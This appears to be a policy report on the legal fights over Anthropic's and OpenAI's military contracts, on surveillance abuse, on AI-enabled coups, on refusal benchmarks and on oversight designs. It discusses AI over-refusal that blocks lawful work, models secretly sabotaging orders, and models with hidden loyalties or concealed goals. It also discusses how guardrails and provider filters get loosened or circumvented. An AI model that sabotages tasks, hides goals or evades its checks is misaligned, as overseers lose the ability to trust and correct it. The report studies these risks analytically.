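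In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Katsas and Rao upheld the exclusion on 25 September, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The majority relied on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude before delivery, which had stopped it "on more than one occasion" from doing what government users asked. Katsas added that the dispute over the overseas operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. The majority considered this ample evidence of a risk that the 2018 Act covers.

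The result depended on the word "manipulate". In Henderson's account, which Reason excerpts, her colleagues took it to mean moving, operating or controlling something for any purpose, as when a person turns a doorknob. Henderson thought the words around it, such as "sabotage", limited the word to deliberately subversive acts. She therefore concluded that the Act did not authorise the exclusion, and she did not decide the First Amendment claim.

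The text gives the majority's reading some support, since the 2018 Act uses "any person" and "manipulate" where the 2010 law uses "adversary" and "subvert". But every supplier controls how its product works, so on this reading it is hard to name a supplier the Act would not cover. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own statements about the threats it had in mind are evidence against that reading.

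| | California court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| **Law** | Section 3252 (2010) | Supply Chain Security Act (2018) |
| **Main fact about Claude** | Anthropic cannot alter it after delivery | Anthropic trains limits into it before delivery |
| **Reason for the government's action** | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| **Chance to respond** | Unlawfully denied beforehand | Fair opportunity after prompt notice |
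| **Result** | Designation unlawful | Exclusion upheld, 2 to 1 |

#### Speech or contract

The courts disagreed about why the government had acted. Lin pointed out that Anthropic's limits had been in force for two years without anyone calling them a security risk, and that the punishment came a day after Amodei's public refusal. Katsas drew the opposite conclusion from the same history. In a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), he noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the department gave it a contract in July 2025 and acted against it only when it rejected the clause.

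The timing fits either explanation, because Amodei's statement of 26 February was both a public criticism and a final refusal. Michael's memorandum is more revealing. His reasons included Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", which supports Lin, but also the company's contract terms.

When the government has mixed motives, much depends on who bears the burden of proof. Once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial motive, Lin required the government to prove that it would have done the same to a company that had kept quiet. Katsas wrote that Anthropic had to prove that its speech caused the exclusion. Lin was also judging harsher measures, including the government-wide ban and the contractor boycott, which are harder to explain as a dispute over one contract.

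#### What the rulings leave open

Both rulings can stand, since they concern different laws and the D.C. Circuit does not supervise courts in California. Together they let civilian agencies use Claude and let the department exclude it from its supply chain. Even so, the NSA, which is part of the department, was reportedly testing a version of Anthropic's Mythos in August.

Neither court decided whether state users should have fewer safeguards than the public. Lin decided that the government had punished Anthropic unlawfully, and Katsas and Rao decided that Hegseth could treat Claude's restrictions as a risk. Neither ruling depends on whether Anthropic's two bans were wise. Katsas wrote that the case raised "profoundly difficult questions" about the military use of AI and left them to the president and the secretary.

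The September ruling could still affect the answer in practice. Other companies also train their models to refuse some requests, so a secretary could use the majority's reasoning against any of them. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade body that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, objects in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves contractors less certain of their position. A provider that wants to keep its military contracts now has a legal as well as a commercial reason to offer a model that refuses less.

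On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

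### OpenAI's wording, clause by clause

OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" and says its contract still protects limits much like Anthropic's. The table compares the contract passages OpenAI has published with the law that would apply without them.

| Subject | Published limit | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| **General permission** | Lawful purposes, consistent with "well-established safety and oversight protocols" | Restates the law; names no protocol |
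| **Autonomous weapons** | No independent control of them where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control" | Restates existing rules |
| **Other high-stakes decisions** | None that already need a human's approval under the same rules | Restates existing rules |
| **Weapons testing** | Rigorous testing under a department directive of January 2023 | Restates the directive, and may preserve that version |
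| **Intelligence work** | Compliance with the Fourth Amendment, FISA and other named rules | Restates existing rules |
| **Private information** | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans, "as consistent with these authorities" | Adds little or nothing |
| **Domestic policing** | None, except as the Posse Comitatus Act and other laws permit | Restates the law |
| **Domestic surveillance (added 2 March)** | No intentional surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws" | May add a limit |
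| **Purchased data (added 2 March)** | No deliberate tracking of Americans with commercially acquired personal data | Adds a limit |

A clause that restates the law still has some use. If an agency breaks a surveillance law, its software supplier ordinarily has no recourse. But if the contract includes that law, OpenAI can end the agreement for breach when it learns of the violation.

The clause on weapons is narrower than OpenAI's public position, which is "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems". The contract forbids this only where some other rule requires human control, and the 2023 directive calls for appropriate human judgement over the use of force but does not require a person to approve every strike. For any weapon that department policy allows to operate without human control, OpenAI has to rely on its technical arrangements rather than on this clause.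 The same is true of its limit on high-stakes decisions, because the contract would not stop the department from automating a decision that no existing rule reserves for a person.

OpenAI also says the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so the department would have to follow the current standards even if the government later relaxed them. This would be valuable, especially for policies that the department can rewrite itself. But the published wording clearly supports this only for the weapons directive, which it identifies by date. It refers to other rules as "applicable law" or by the year Congress first passed them, and Congress has amended FISA many times since 1978. An unpublished clause may fix the date for all of them.

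The additions of 2 March are stronger, though the phrase "consistent with applicable laws" makes the first of them ambiguous. Under FISA, a court can authorise the government to wiretap an American suspected of working for a foreign power. If the phrase only means that the ban agrees with the law, the department may not use OpenAI's model in that investigation. If it limits the ban to surveillance that the law forbids, the department may use the model, and the sentence adds no restriction beyond existing law.

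The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave another gap. An analyst who follows a foreign agent will also learn about the Americans the agent meets, and the contract does not clearly forbid that.

OpenAI says the department also "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the system. That promise does not appear in the two sentences of new contract language the company published. If it is binding, it adds a limit, although the parties could remove it by signing another agreement.

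### Buying data about citizens

Many phone apps record where their users go, and data brokers sell the records. Suppose a defence agency buys a year of these records for a million phones in Ohio and asks a model to list everyone who attended a protest, along with where they live and whom they meet.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the police generally need a warrant to make a phone company hand over a week or more of a customer's location records. The Court did not decide whether officials need one to buy similar records from a broker. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not think a warrant was required. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to require a court order for such purchases, but the Senate never voted on it.

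Analysing the records used to be a large obstacle. If an analyst spent ten minutes on each phone's movements, a million phones would take about 167,000 hours, or 83 years of full-time work. Ten thousand copies of a model working at the same pace would finish in about 17 hours. The agency's legal power to buy the data would be the same either way.

Under a bare "any lawful use" clause, the agency may go ahead if its lawyers conclude that the purchase and the analysis are legal. The lawyers might still object to singling out protesters, since the First Amendment protects peaceful protest. The agency could avoid much of that difficulty by asking for everyone who regularly visits a port, supposedly to look for smugglers. This would give it a respectable reason for mapping many innocent people's lives.

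OpenAI's original wording would probably not have stopped the agency either. It protected "private information", but information that anyone can buy counts as publicly available under the department's intelligence manual. It also forbade only "unconstrained" monitoring, and a search limited to one port is constrained.

The 2 March wording covers this case, because the agency would be deliberately tracking Americans with purchased data. On paper, it is stricter in one respect than Anthropic's ban on "mass surveillance of Americans", because it could also protect a single person. Anthropic's ban would prohibit searching a million phones, but perhaps not searching for one journalist.

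The department therefore accepted a limit on purchased data the day before Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. If it believed that such tracking was legal, it had agreed to give up a lawful use, which it had said no supplier could ask it to do. If it believed that the tracking was already illegal, which is how OpenAI understood its view of mass domestic surveillance, then Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance would have restricted it little. The best remaining explanation for why it treated the two companies differently is that it wanted to decide for itself what counted as surveillance. OpenAI's wording gives it some room to do so, because the sentence on purchased data states what "the Department understands" the limit to mean.

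A contract also binds only the supplier that signs it. An agency barred from giving the Ohio records to OpenAI's model could give them to another company's model under looser terms, or to an open-weight model on its own computers. A law requiring a warrant for the purchase would apply whichever model the agency used.

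## The risk that officials abuse a less restricted model

A contract or a warrant requirement restrains only officials who obey it or expect to be caught breaking it. An official may still use a model for private ends, such as finding out whom a spouse is texting. An agency may exceed its legal authority while trying to do its job. A country's leaders may turn the state against its own constitution, for example by sending troops to stop a parliament from voting.

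| Abuse | What can stop it | Why that may fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Private misuse by an official** | Usage logs that somebody else reads; technical limits on searches | A private search can look like ordinary work |
| **An agency exceeding its authority** | Courts, inspectors, approval rules, contract terms | The agency interprets the rules and holds most of the evidence |
| **Leaders acting against the constitution** | Officials who refuse orders, and perhaps models that refuse too | Leaders can replace officials, and may be able to replace models |

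### Officials who spied on their partners

In August 2013 Senator Charles Grassley asked the NSA about staff who had deliberately misused its surveillance powers. The NSA Office of the Inspector General (2013) reported 12 proven cases since the start of 2003. At least seven involved a spouse, a partner or a former partner. One staff member found a foreign number in her husband's phone, suspected an affair, and used the agency's systems to collect calls on that number, including her husband's. Another, posted abroad, targeted the phones of foreign women for about five years, until a woman he was sleeping with told another government employee that she suspected he was doing so.

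Reviews of search logs uncovered four of the cases, one of them within four days. Five others came out through confessions or polygraph tests, in one case seven years after the search. The list leaves out anyone who was never caught and never confessed, so 12 is a minimum. Seven of the offenders retired or resigned before a final penalty took effect, and the letter records no prosecutions.

A technical limit stopped one employee from searching for his own home number. The system blocked the search because the number belonged to an American, without anyone having to know his motives. It allowed him to search for his girlfriend's number because she was foreign.

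Trained refusals would have added little protection. A foreign phone number doesn't show that its owner is an official's girlfriend, so a model would have no reason to refuse to analyse her calls. It might refuse if the user asked whether a husband was having an affair, but officials would soon learn not to mention the affair. AI could also make misuse for personal reasons more tempting. Another NSA employee collected a girlfriend's calls for about a month, and a model could have summarised them in minutes.

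### The FBI's searches for Americans

Section 702 of FISA lets intelligence agencies make American companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. This also collects messages from Americans who are in touch with those foreigners, and the FBI can search the collected messages for an American's communications without a warrant.

In May 2023 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which oversees the programme, released an opinion on these searches. McBrien's *Unsealed Surveillance Court Document Reveals 702 Misuse* (2023) reports that the FBI had used the database improperly 278,000 times, including to search for crime victims, suspects in the January 6 attack on the Capitol, and people arrested at protests over the police killing of George Floyd. One search covered 19,000 donors to a losing congressional candidate. Judge Rudolph Contreras called the problems "persistent and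 widespread" and warned of tighter limits if they continued, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *FBI misused surveillance tool on Jan. 6 suspects, BLM arrestees and others* (2023).

In its next opinion, from April 2023, the court found that the FBI had also searched for a US senator, a state senator, and a state judge who had complained to the FBI about a police chief. EPIC's *Newly Released FISC Opinion Reveals FBI Improperly Searched for U.S. Senator* (2023) adds that the court saw progress in curbing broad searches without suspicion.

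The FBI had by then changed its training, oversight and search procedures, and in 2024 Congress wrote the bureau's internal approval rules into law. Official figures in *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers* show that the FBI's searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 57,094 in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024. They rose 34% to 7,413 in 2025, though the intelligence agencies' annual report says the number "slightly increased". These totals include proper searches, so they don't show how many were improper.

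The FBI still approves its own searches of Americans' messages collected under Section 702. The law lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection continues because the FISA court had approved a year of it in March. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that more than 25 civil society groups want Congress to require a warrant for these searches if it restores the law. By mid-November Congress had not decided whether to include the restoration in its annual defence bill.

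The steep fall in searches followed changes to human procedures, without software that refused requests. A less restricted model could still make an improper search more harmful. After a search for 19,000 donors, for example, it could read everything the search returned and write a profile of each donor. A model might refuse to profile people described as a candidate's donors, but it would have little reason to refuse if the same names were on an unlabelled list. Requiring a supervisor or judge to approve the search would cover both lists.

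### How AI could help leaders seize power

Approval rules are much weaker when the people at the top want to break them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize control of an established democracy. Even dictators need soldiers to fight for them and civil servants to carry out their decisions, and both can refuse. AI systems that outperformed the best human experts could replace those soldiers and civil servants.

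One danger is that a less restricted model would be loyal to its institution's leaders. Suppose an army buys robots during a crisis and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which takes priority. The robots might then carry out an illegal order. A head of state could push for obedient robots without arousing suspicion, because commanding the army is part of the job.

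AI systems could also have hidden loyalties. A company executive, an official or a foreign spy might secretly train a model to serve them. If that model helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them, and eventually to military systems. Researchers have already trained models to hide a goal until they can act on it. Forethought wrote in 2025 that such deception was still basic and easy to detect, but could become much harder to detect as models grew more capable.

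A few people might also have exclusive access to the best models. Some employees of AI companies already use helpful-only models months before the public gets a restricted version. Forethought expects companies to share dangerous abilities with fewer people as models improve, while executives and heads of state demand full access. These leaders could use that access to plan a coup, look for weaknesses in the constitution or hack the army's machines. Exclusive access would also make it easier to plant loyalties in AI systems that nobody else could detect.

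A government variant is a mild form of exclusive access. Training it to refuse officials as rarely as possible would also make it more likely to be loyal to leaders. Hidden loyalties are a separate problem, because a model that keeps every ordinary refusal could still have one. Forethought's remedies for hidden loyalties include auditing models and buying critical systems from several independent suppliers.

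The full argument depends on AI far more capable than the models of April 2025. The dangers from loyal systems also depend on armies or ministries having given them important work. Models have improved a great deal since then, but no army has replaced its soldiers with them. The nearer danger is that leaders use AI for surveillance, censorship and targeting opponents, because much of that work is reading and sorting text.

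### Soldiers who refuse, and models that might

Forethought calls people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders "a crucial check on power". South Korea provides a recent example. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. The constitution lets the Assembly end martial law by a majority vote, and 190 members got into the chamber and did so within three hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it found that he had ordered troops to drag lawmakers out. It attributed the quick vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

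Soldiers are an unreliable check on abuse of power. Some of Yoon's troops broke into South Korea's National Assembly building, and in other countries soldiers have led the coup. A model trained to refuse orders to help seize power might be more dependable in some respects, but it would differ from a group of soldiers in several ways.

When an order needs many soldiers, each of them can refuse separately. Suppose it needs 20 officers, each with an independent 10% chance of refusing. The chance that all 20 obey is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If copies of one model replace the officers, and there is a 10% chance that its training makes it refuse, the chance that the order is carried out is 90%. Real officers influence one another, so the actual difference is smaller. Using identical copies could also help, because if the training works, every copy refuses and the leader cannot find a more willing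 one.

Leaders can also keep asking after a model refuses. If it refuses 90% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 20 times has an 88% chance of getting at least one answer. Refusals that discourage a casual user may therefore hardly slow a president's staff.

Many of the soldiers in Seoul moved slowly without openly refusing. A model that secretly did poor work to thwart an order would be dangerous, because nobody could trust it in a real war. Open refusal is safer, but the leader would know at once to use something else.

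The political scientist Andrew Hall wrote in his newsletter, Free Systems, that the head of an AI company or a powerful official can always get around a model's guardrails. But guardrails may still help if getting around them takes too long. Yoon's attempt to impose martial law in South Korea collapsed in about six hours, and a leader in that position might not have time to retrain a model or install another. Leaders who dismantle a democracy over several years would have time to switch to an open-weight model that has been trained not to refuse.

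### AI that follows the law

A provider that wants its model to refuse some official orders has to decide which ones. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose designing AI agents, meaning systems that can do computer-based work as well as human experts, to obey human laws. Under the stricter definition in O'Keefe's earlier essay *Law-Following AI 1*, the system interprets a defined set of laws by legal methods, as if they applied to it as they would to a human, and obeys them whether or not its user wants it to. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that governments should verify that such agents follow the law before giving them official power.

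*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) describes the framework's main legal innovation as giving AI agents duties without the full rights of a legal person. Under this approach, the law would forbid an agent to carry out an illegal wiretap, much as it forbids an officer, but would not give the agent a right to own property.

The proposal for a law-following model is a good answer to Hegseth's demand for Claude "for every LAWFUL purpose". If the Department of War wants only lawful uses, a model that refuses only unlawful ones would allow every use the department has asked for. But the department would no longer be the first to judge what is lawful. The model would also permit some things that Anthropic's two bans forbid, such as mass surveillance by legal means.

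#### Disputed law

US courts have not settled whether an agency needs a warrant to buy Americans' location records. A model that always accepts the agency's legal opinion does little to stop the agency from exceeding its authority, but one that refuses whenever lawyers disagree will block programmes that courts would have upheld. A model could instead refuse only clear violations and record its doubts about the rest. But Forethought warns that leaders could use AI to write legal arguments that persuade a military system to help with a coup.

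#### Secret facts

The FBI's search for a US senator was improper, but a lawful search might look the same. The FBI classifies some searches as "victim" queries, and a senator could be the victim of foreign hackers. Whether the search is legal then depends on intelligence the model may not have.

#### Emergency powers

South Korea's constitution allows martial law in a war or a similar emergency. A model on a closed network could not easily have verified whether such an emergency existed. But it would not have needed to verify this to refuse to help keep lawmakers out of the National Assembly, because the constitution lets the Assembly end martial law. A few rules against acts that no emergency permits are easier to apply than a general duty to judge whether an emergency exists. Providers and governments would have to agree on these rules before a crisis, because Forethought expects new AI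 systems to get less scrutiny during one.

### Tests of whether models refuse

Few tests measure whether models refuse to help with unlawful surveillance or seizures of power, and most of them are from 2026. For *The Dictatorship Eval*, Hall tested five models in March 2026 on 138 scenarios at six levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, he asked directly for help with projects such as a facial recognition system for identifying protest organisers. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request. Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of them, Grok 4 resisted half, and DeepSeek V3.2 resisted just over a fifth.

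In the hardest scenarios, Hall asked for routine changes to software whose authoritarian purpose was plain from the code, and all five models complied almost every time. GPT-5.4, for example, fixed a fault in a social credit database. Refusals were very rare, though Opus 4.6 once refused to improve code for identifying dissidents. AI models scored the answers, and Hall had not yet checked a sample against human judgements, but the difference between the easiest and hardest scenarios is too large for a few scoring errors to explain. The high compliance in the hardest scenarios is the most worrying result for government use, because an agency building a tracking system will usually divide the work into small programming tasks.

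Anthropic used Hall's idea in its testing. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes about 2,600 sessions in which another AI model probed Opus 4.8 in simulated situations and a third model scored its behaviour. One of the probing models was a helpful-only version of Claude, which Anthropic expected to be especially good at drawing out misuse. One score covered help with planning coups, tampering with elections and politically motivated surveillance. Hall wrote that Claude's results on this score had kept improving with Opus 4.8, though Mythos appeared to do even better. He also said that Anthropic was using his test in training, so later scores may partly reflect that training. He called for new scenarios that developers cannot see. For misuse overall, Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 still occasionally complied with extreme requests without an elaborate jailbreak.

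Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *PowerBench*, tested 24 American and Chinese models on 576 requests for help with shifting power, in settings from the office to government. The results for users who stated no nationality were:

| Request | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Gain power at nobody's expense | 3.1% |
| Reduce another party's power | 14.5% |
| Take power from another party | 23.6% |
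| Take power from one person | 13.8% |
| Take power from a whole society | 41.3% |

The models helped with most requests to take power from a whole society. None of the requests mentioned illegal methods, so some of this help may have been proper. Martorell and colleagues switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning and recorded only the first answer, so a persistent user might get more help.

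Models that refused more of these requests also tended to refuse more of a separate set that would not shift anyone's power. If the same training produces both kinds of refusal, meeting the Pentagon's request for "minimal refusal rates" could also make a model more willing to help somebody seize power. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from comparing different models. A provider could check by running the test on the same model before and after reducing its refusals.

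Other tests cover related questions. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) describes SocialHarmBench, a set of 585 requests whose categories include surveillance. The set leaves out any request that might be innocent, but many of an official's requests would look innocent. In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and Neudert (2026) found that most of 17 models would sometimes help authoritarian states influence public opinion abroad.

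The tests also overlap. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) uses 96 requests adapted from Hall's, and Anthropic's score is based on his idea too, so a flaw in his approach could affect several results. None of the tests used a government variant, so they cannot show how Claude Gov or the Pentagon's version of an OpenAI model would respond.

### Objections to relying on refusals

Critics object that a company also holds unaccountable power when it trains a model, because its engineers decide what counts as authoritarian for every user. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, warns in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) that a model's refusals to engage in political criticism may suppress expression in every product that uses the model, and that users may not notice. Some models refused without giving a reason. Forethought also considers AI executives among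 the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup, so relying on them alone to prevent one would be unwise.

Refusals may even help officials who abuse their power. *Blind Refusal* (2026) tested 18 versions of models on requests for help in getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority. The models refused 75.4% of the time, often after discussing why the rule might not deserve to be followed. After a coup, a model that behaves this way might refuse to help citizens evade the new rulers' decrees.

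A company that only refuses requests has less power than one that gives orders, because the official can still use another supplier or, if the agency has enough staff, do the task by hand. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by deciding which official requests a model must refuse. This would also settle much of the argument over whether a company may set such limits by contract.

A second objection is that a model cannot verify classified facts, such as an analyst's claim that a secret court order exists, just as it cannot tell a detective's real warrant from a forged one. A model that refused every request based on such a claim would be useless for much lawful work, but if it accepted every claim, anyone could get past its refusals by lying. The NSA's blocked search suggests a partial solution: the agency's system could supply the relevant facts, such as the court order, directly to the model.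 A leader who controls that system could still put a false order in it.

Over-refusal can also lead to deaths. Suppose an analyst learns at midnight that a suspect plans to bomb a train in the morning, and asks a model which of 5,000 phones belong to accomplices. The model might refuse because the request resembles mass surveillance, and the analyst could lose the hours needed to find them. Senior officials made a similar argument about Section 702 in their autumn letter to Congress, warning that delay in restoring it endangered Americans at home and troops abroad. No public case shows that a model's refusal has led to a death, but secrecy would make such a case hard to discover.

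Because abuse is rare, even an accurate model may refuse far more proper requests than improper ones. Suppose officials make 100,000 requests, ten of which are abusive, and the model refuses 90% of the abusive requests and 1% of the rest. It stops nine abuses and blocks about 1,000 legitimate requests, or about 111 for each abuse it stops. If a supervisor can override a mistaken refusal in two minutes, that delay may be acceptable for preventing private misuse, but a supervisor who is part of the plot can override the correct refusals too.

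How much legitimate work a restriction blocks also depends on what the model refuses to do. A ban on analysing Americans' phone records would interfere with kidnapping and terrorism investigations every week, but a ban on helping to detain lawmakers before a vote would block very little legitimate work. The second ban would also apply when the courts and inspectors who might otherwise intervene are themselves under threat.

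## Oversight, and designs for limited exceptions

When a model refuses very little, other people have to check the official who uses it. How strong those checks are depends on whether anyone records each use, who can read the record, who can stop the use, and who is accountable if something goes wrong.

The answers depend on one another. Someone with the power to stop a search can't do so if they never learn of it, and a complete record achieves little if only the unit that ran the search can open it.

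### Classified deployments

The table compares two AI deployments with a US criminal wiretap, another secret activity that would be a crime for a private person.

| | Claude on Department of War systems | OpenAI on classified networks | Criminal wiretap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Does anyone record each use?** | Monitor scores prompts for risk; rules on keeping full prompts undisclosed | OpenAI runs classifiers; what it keeps is undisclosed | Police record the calls |
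| **Who can read the record?** | The department and its contractors | OpenAI's cleared staff, to an undisclosed extent | A judge, and usually the defendant at a trial |
| **Who can stop the use?** | The department | The department or OpenAI | The judge |
| **Who answers for it?** | Commanders, under general military rules | Commanders, under general military rules | The officer who applied and the official who approved |

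Contracts can limit the record further. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* points out that government contracts often require zero data retention, which bars the provider from keeping prompts or answers. Agencies have a good reason to ask for this, since a company that stores classified prompts is one more target for spies. But the provider then cannot investigate a suspected breach of its terms afterward. The agency may still keep its own log, but then only the agency can read it.

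Claude reportedly assisted with targeting in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Maven, the military's targeting system, is made by the software company Palantir and reportedly ran Claude at the time. In June, according to The Next Web, Dario Amodei said that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in that strike. Newsweek reported in November that US officials blamed the strike on outdated intelligence, unheeded warnings and over-reliance on AI, and that the Pentagon had not released its findings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

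Amodei's ignorance is unsurprising, because Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts. It also isn't a failure in itself, since nobody expects a missile's maker to know why an officer fired it. But somebody outside the chain of command needs to be able to find out. With a full log, an investigator could see what information the system had about the school, how old that information was, whether a model recommended the target, and who approved the strike.

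### The secret testing framework

The US government has also kept secret its voluntary framework for testing new models, which Trump ordered in June. The White House met its 1 August deadline, but Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that it would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it.

Protect Democracy, a US nonprofit, requested the records in August and sued on 1 September. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), it complained that the administration had also not identified the participating companies or the framework's legal basis. The government produced 132 pages that month. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) says they revealed the framework only "very partly". The two sides then agreed on a narrower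 request.

On 30 October the government refused that request too. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that officials withheld all 60 pages they found, including the seven-page framework. They cited exemptions for classified information, material that other laws protect, and internal deliberations and legal advice.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable. If the NSA published its hacking tests, developers could train models to score just below the threshold. A list of the "trusted partners" who get early access might help spies choose targets. A statement of the framework's legal authority, which Protect Democracy had also requested, seems harder for an enemy to exploit. Without that statement, a company that thinks officials have treated it unfairly cannot easily tell which limits those officials have to respect.

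### What wiretap law adds

Wiretap law combines secrecy with later disclosure. Under a 1968 federal law, police seeking a wiretap order must tell a judge why ordinary methods have failed or would probably fail. An order lasts at most 30 days, though the judge can extend it. When it ends, the police give the recordings to the judge to seal, and the people named in the order usually learn about it within 90 days.

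The courts also publish yearly wiretap statistics, including the number of wiretaps, the suspected crimes, the costs and the arrests. Outsiders can use these figures to test official claims, as Matt Blaze did with the prediction that encryption would defeat the police. The figures don't prove that each wiretap was justified, because judges almost never refuse an application. No published figures let outsiders test the claim that AI models' refusals delay military work.

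National security wiretaps are more secret, and their targets usually never learn of them. Even so, the intelligence agencies publish how often the FBI searches for Americans in messages collected under Section 702. Without identifying any target, an agency with a less restricted model could publish how many exemptions it holds, which broad subjects they cover, how many staff they apply to, and how many suspected misuses its inspectors confirmed.

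### Narrower permission

#### A task instead of an institution

A provider can lift one kind of refusal for one kind of work. Translators at an intelligence agency, for example, could have a model that handles classified documents freely but still refuses to write code for cyberattacks. A thief with a translator's password would gain little, and a dishonest translator could not use the model to break into a phone.

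Limited exceptions are difficult to apply because real work crosses their boundaries. A translator who finds computer code in an intercepted message would have to pass it to a colleague or ask for wider permission. Applying for an exception can also reveal secrets. If an agency asks to analyse the software in one country's missiles, the provider learns that the agency has obtained that software.

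The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, a bill that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June, applies a similar idea to autonomous weapons. The Pentagon could build a few defensive types under general conditions, but could field any other type only after Congress passed a resolution naming the system and its mission.

#### Hosted access only

If the weights stay with the provider or its cloud partner, many agencies can use a model without each holding a copy. This is the best available protection against theft of the weights. It protects less against abuse, although the provider can cut off an agency that breaks its terms.

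Hosted access is slow or useless for a submarine crew without a reliable connection. It also exposes a mission to the supplier's outages and to orders from other parts of the government, such as the export order that cut parts of the NSA off from Mythos 5. An agency could keep a second supplier for emergencies, but it would then have another set of passwords and prompts to protect.

#### Safeguards run by the provider

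A provider that runs its own classifiers, as OpenAI says it does for the Pentagon, can detect a stolen login or a forbidden use as it happens, and officials using the model cannot turn the classifiers off.

The provider's staff need security clearances and have to see at least some classified prompts. Officials can also fairly object that a company's filter might block a lawful order during a battle. Google has reportedly promised to adjust its filters at the government's request. That resolves the objection but removes much of the protection against abuse, because the people the filters restrain can ask to have them loosened. An override that lasts an hour and alerts an inspector outside the unit would keep more of that protection.

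#### Approval by two people

Two-person approval makes it harder for one dishonest official to act alone, which was also the purpose of Clipper's two escrow agencies. Suppose one official in 100 would approve an improper request. If two officials decide independently, both will approve it one time in 10,000. If the second always trusts the first, the chance returns to one in 100, and it may be much higher if a corrupt minister picked both.

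Requiring two-person approval also limits leaks, because a stolen password will not unlock the most dangerous requests without the second person. It is practical for rare requests with serious consequences, such as writing a working attack, if a second person is on duty at night. But an analyst cannot wait for a signature on each of 500 translations. Forethought suggests two-person approval for autonomous weapons, to make them harder to use against domestic opponents.

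#### Expiry dates

Exceptions tend to last longer than the reasons for them. Export-grade encryption, for example, lasted 15 years longer. An expiry date forces someone to ask whether the exception is still necessary. Under Gillibrand's bill, permission for an autonomous weapon would end after three years, and the secretary could renew it only by certifying that the weapon had stayed within its approved limits.

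An expiry date on an exception works well for a hosted account, because the provider can restore the filters automatically. It is much weaker when the agency holds the weights, because the model keeps running until somebody deletes it. An exception that expires in the middle of an operation can also cause harm, so the agency needs a warning and a quick way to renew.

Congress left a gap of this kind in an existing law. When the Pentagon waives its review of an autonomous weapon, it must tell Congress how long it expects the waiver to last. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) note that the Pentagon does not have to send an update if the waiver runs longer, and they recommend requiring one.

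### Records and outside readers

#### Logs as federal records

Forethought wants agencies to log all their use of AI and the logs to count as federal records. An agency may not destroy such records without the approval of the National Archives, so an official who deleted an embarrassing log without that approval would be breaking the law even if nobody had asked to see it. Forethought adds that AI systems are in principle easier to audit than people, because they "think out loud" and automatically create records that other AI systems can search.

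Logging hardly slows anyone down. It helps investigators find out what a thief took, but it doesn't prevent a leak. The main drawback is the risk to secrecy, since spies would want the log as much as the surveillance records that Salt Typhoon stole. The agency therefore has to protect the log from both outsiders and the officials whose work it records.

#### Automatic flags to a court or committee

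Forethought also proposes that software report suspicious AI behaviour to an oversight body, ideally something like the FISA court or a congressional committee. An official's superiors could not suppress such a report, so this is one of the few designs that might expose abuse ordered by top officials.

False alarms are a serious problem. If a department made a million requests a day and the software wrongly flagged one in 10,000, the court would receive 100 false alarms a day. The FISA court has only 11 judges, who also hear cases in their home districts. They would need technical staff to sort the flags, each of whom would have to see classified prompts.

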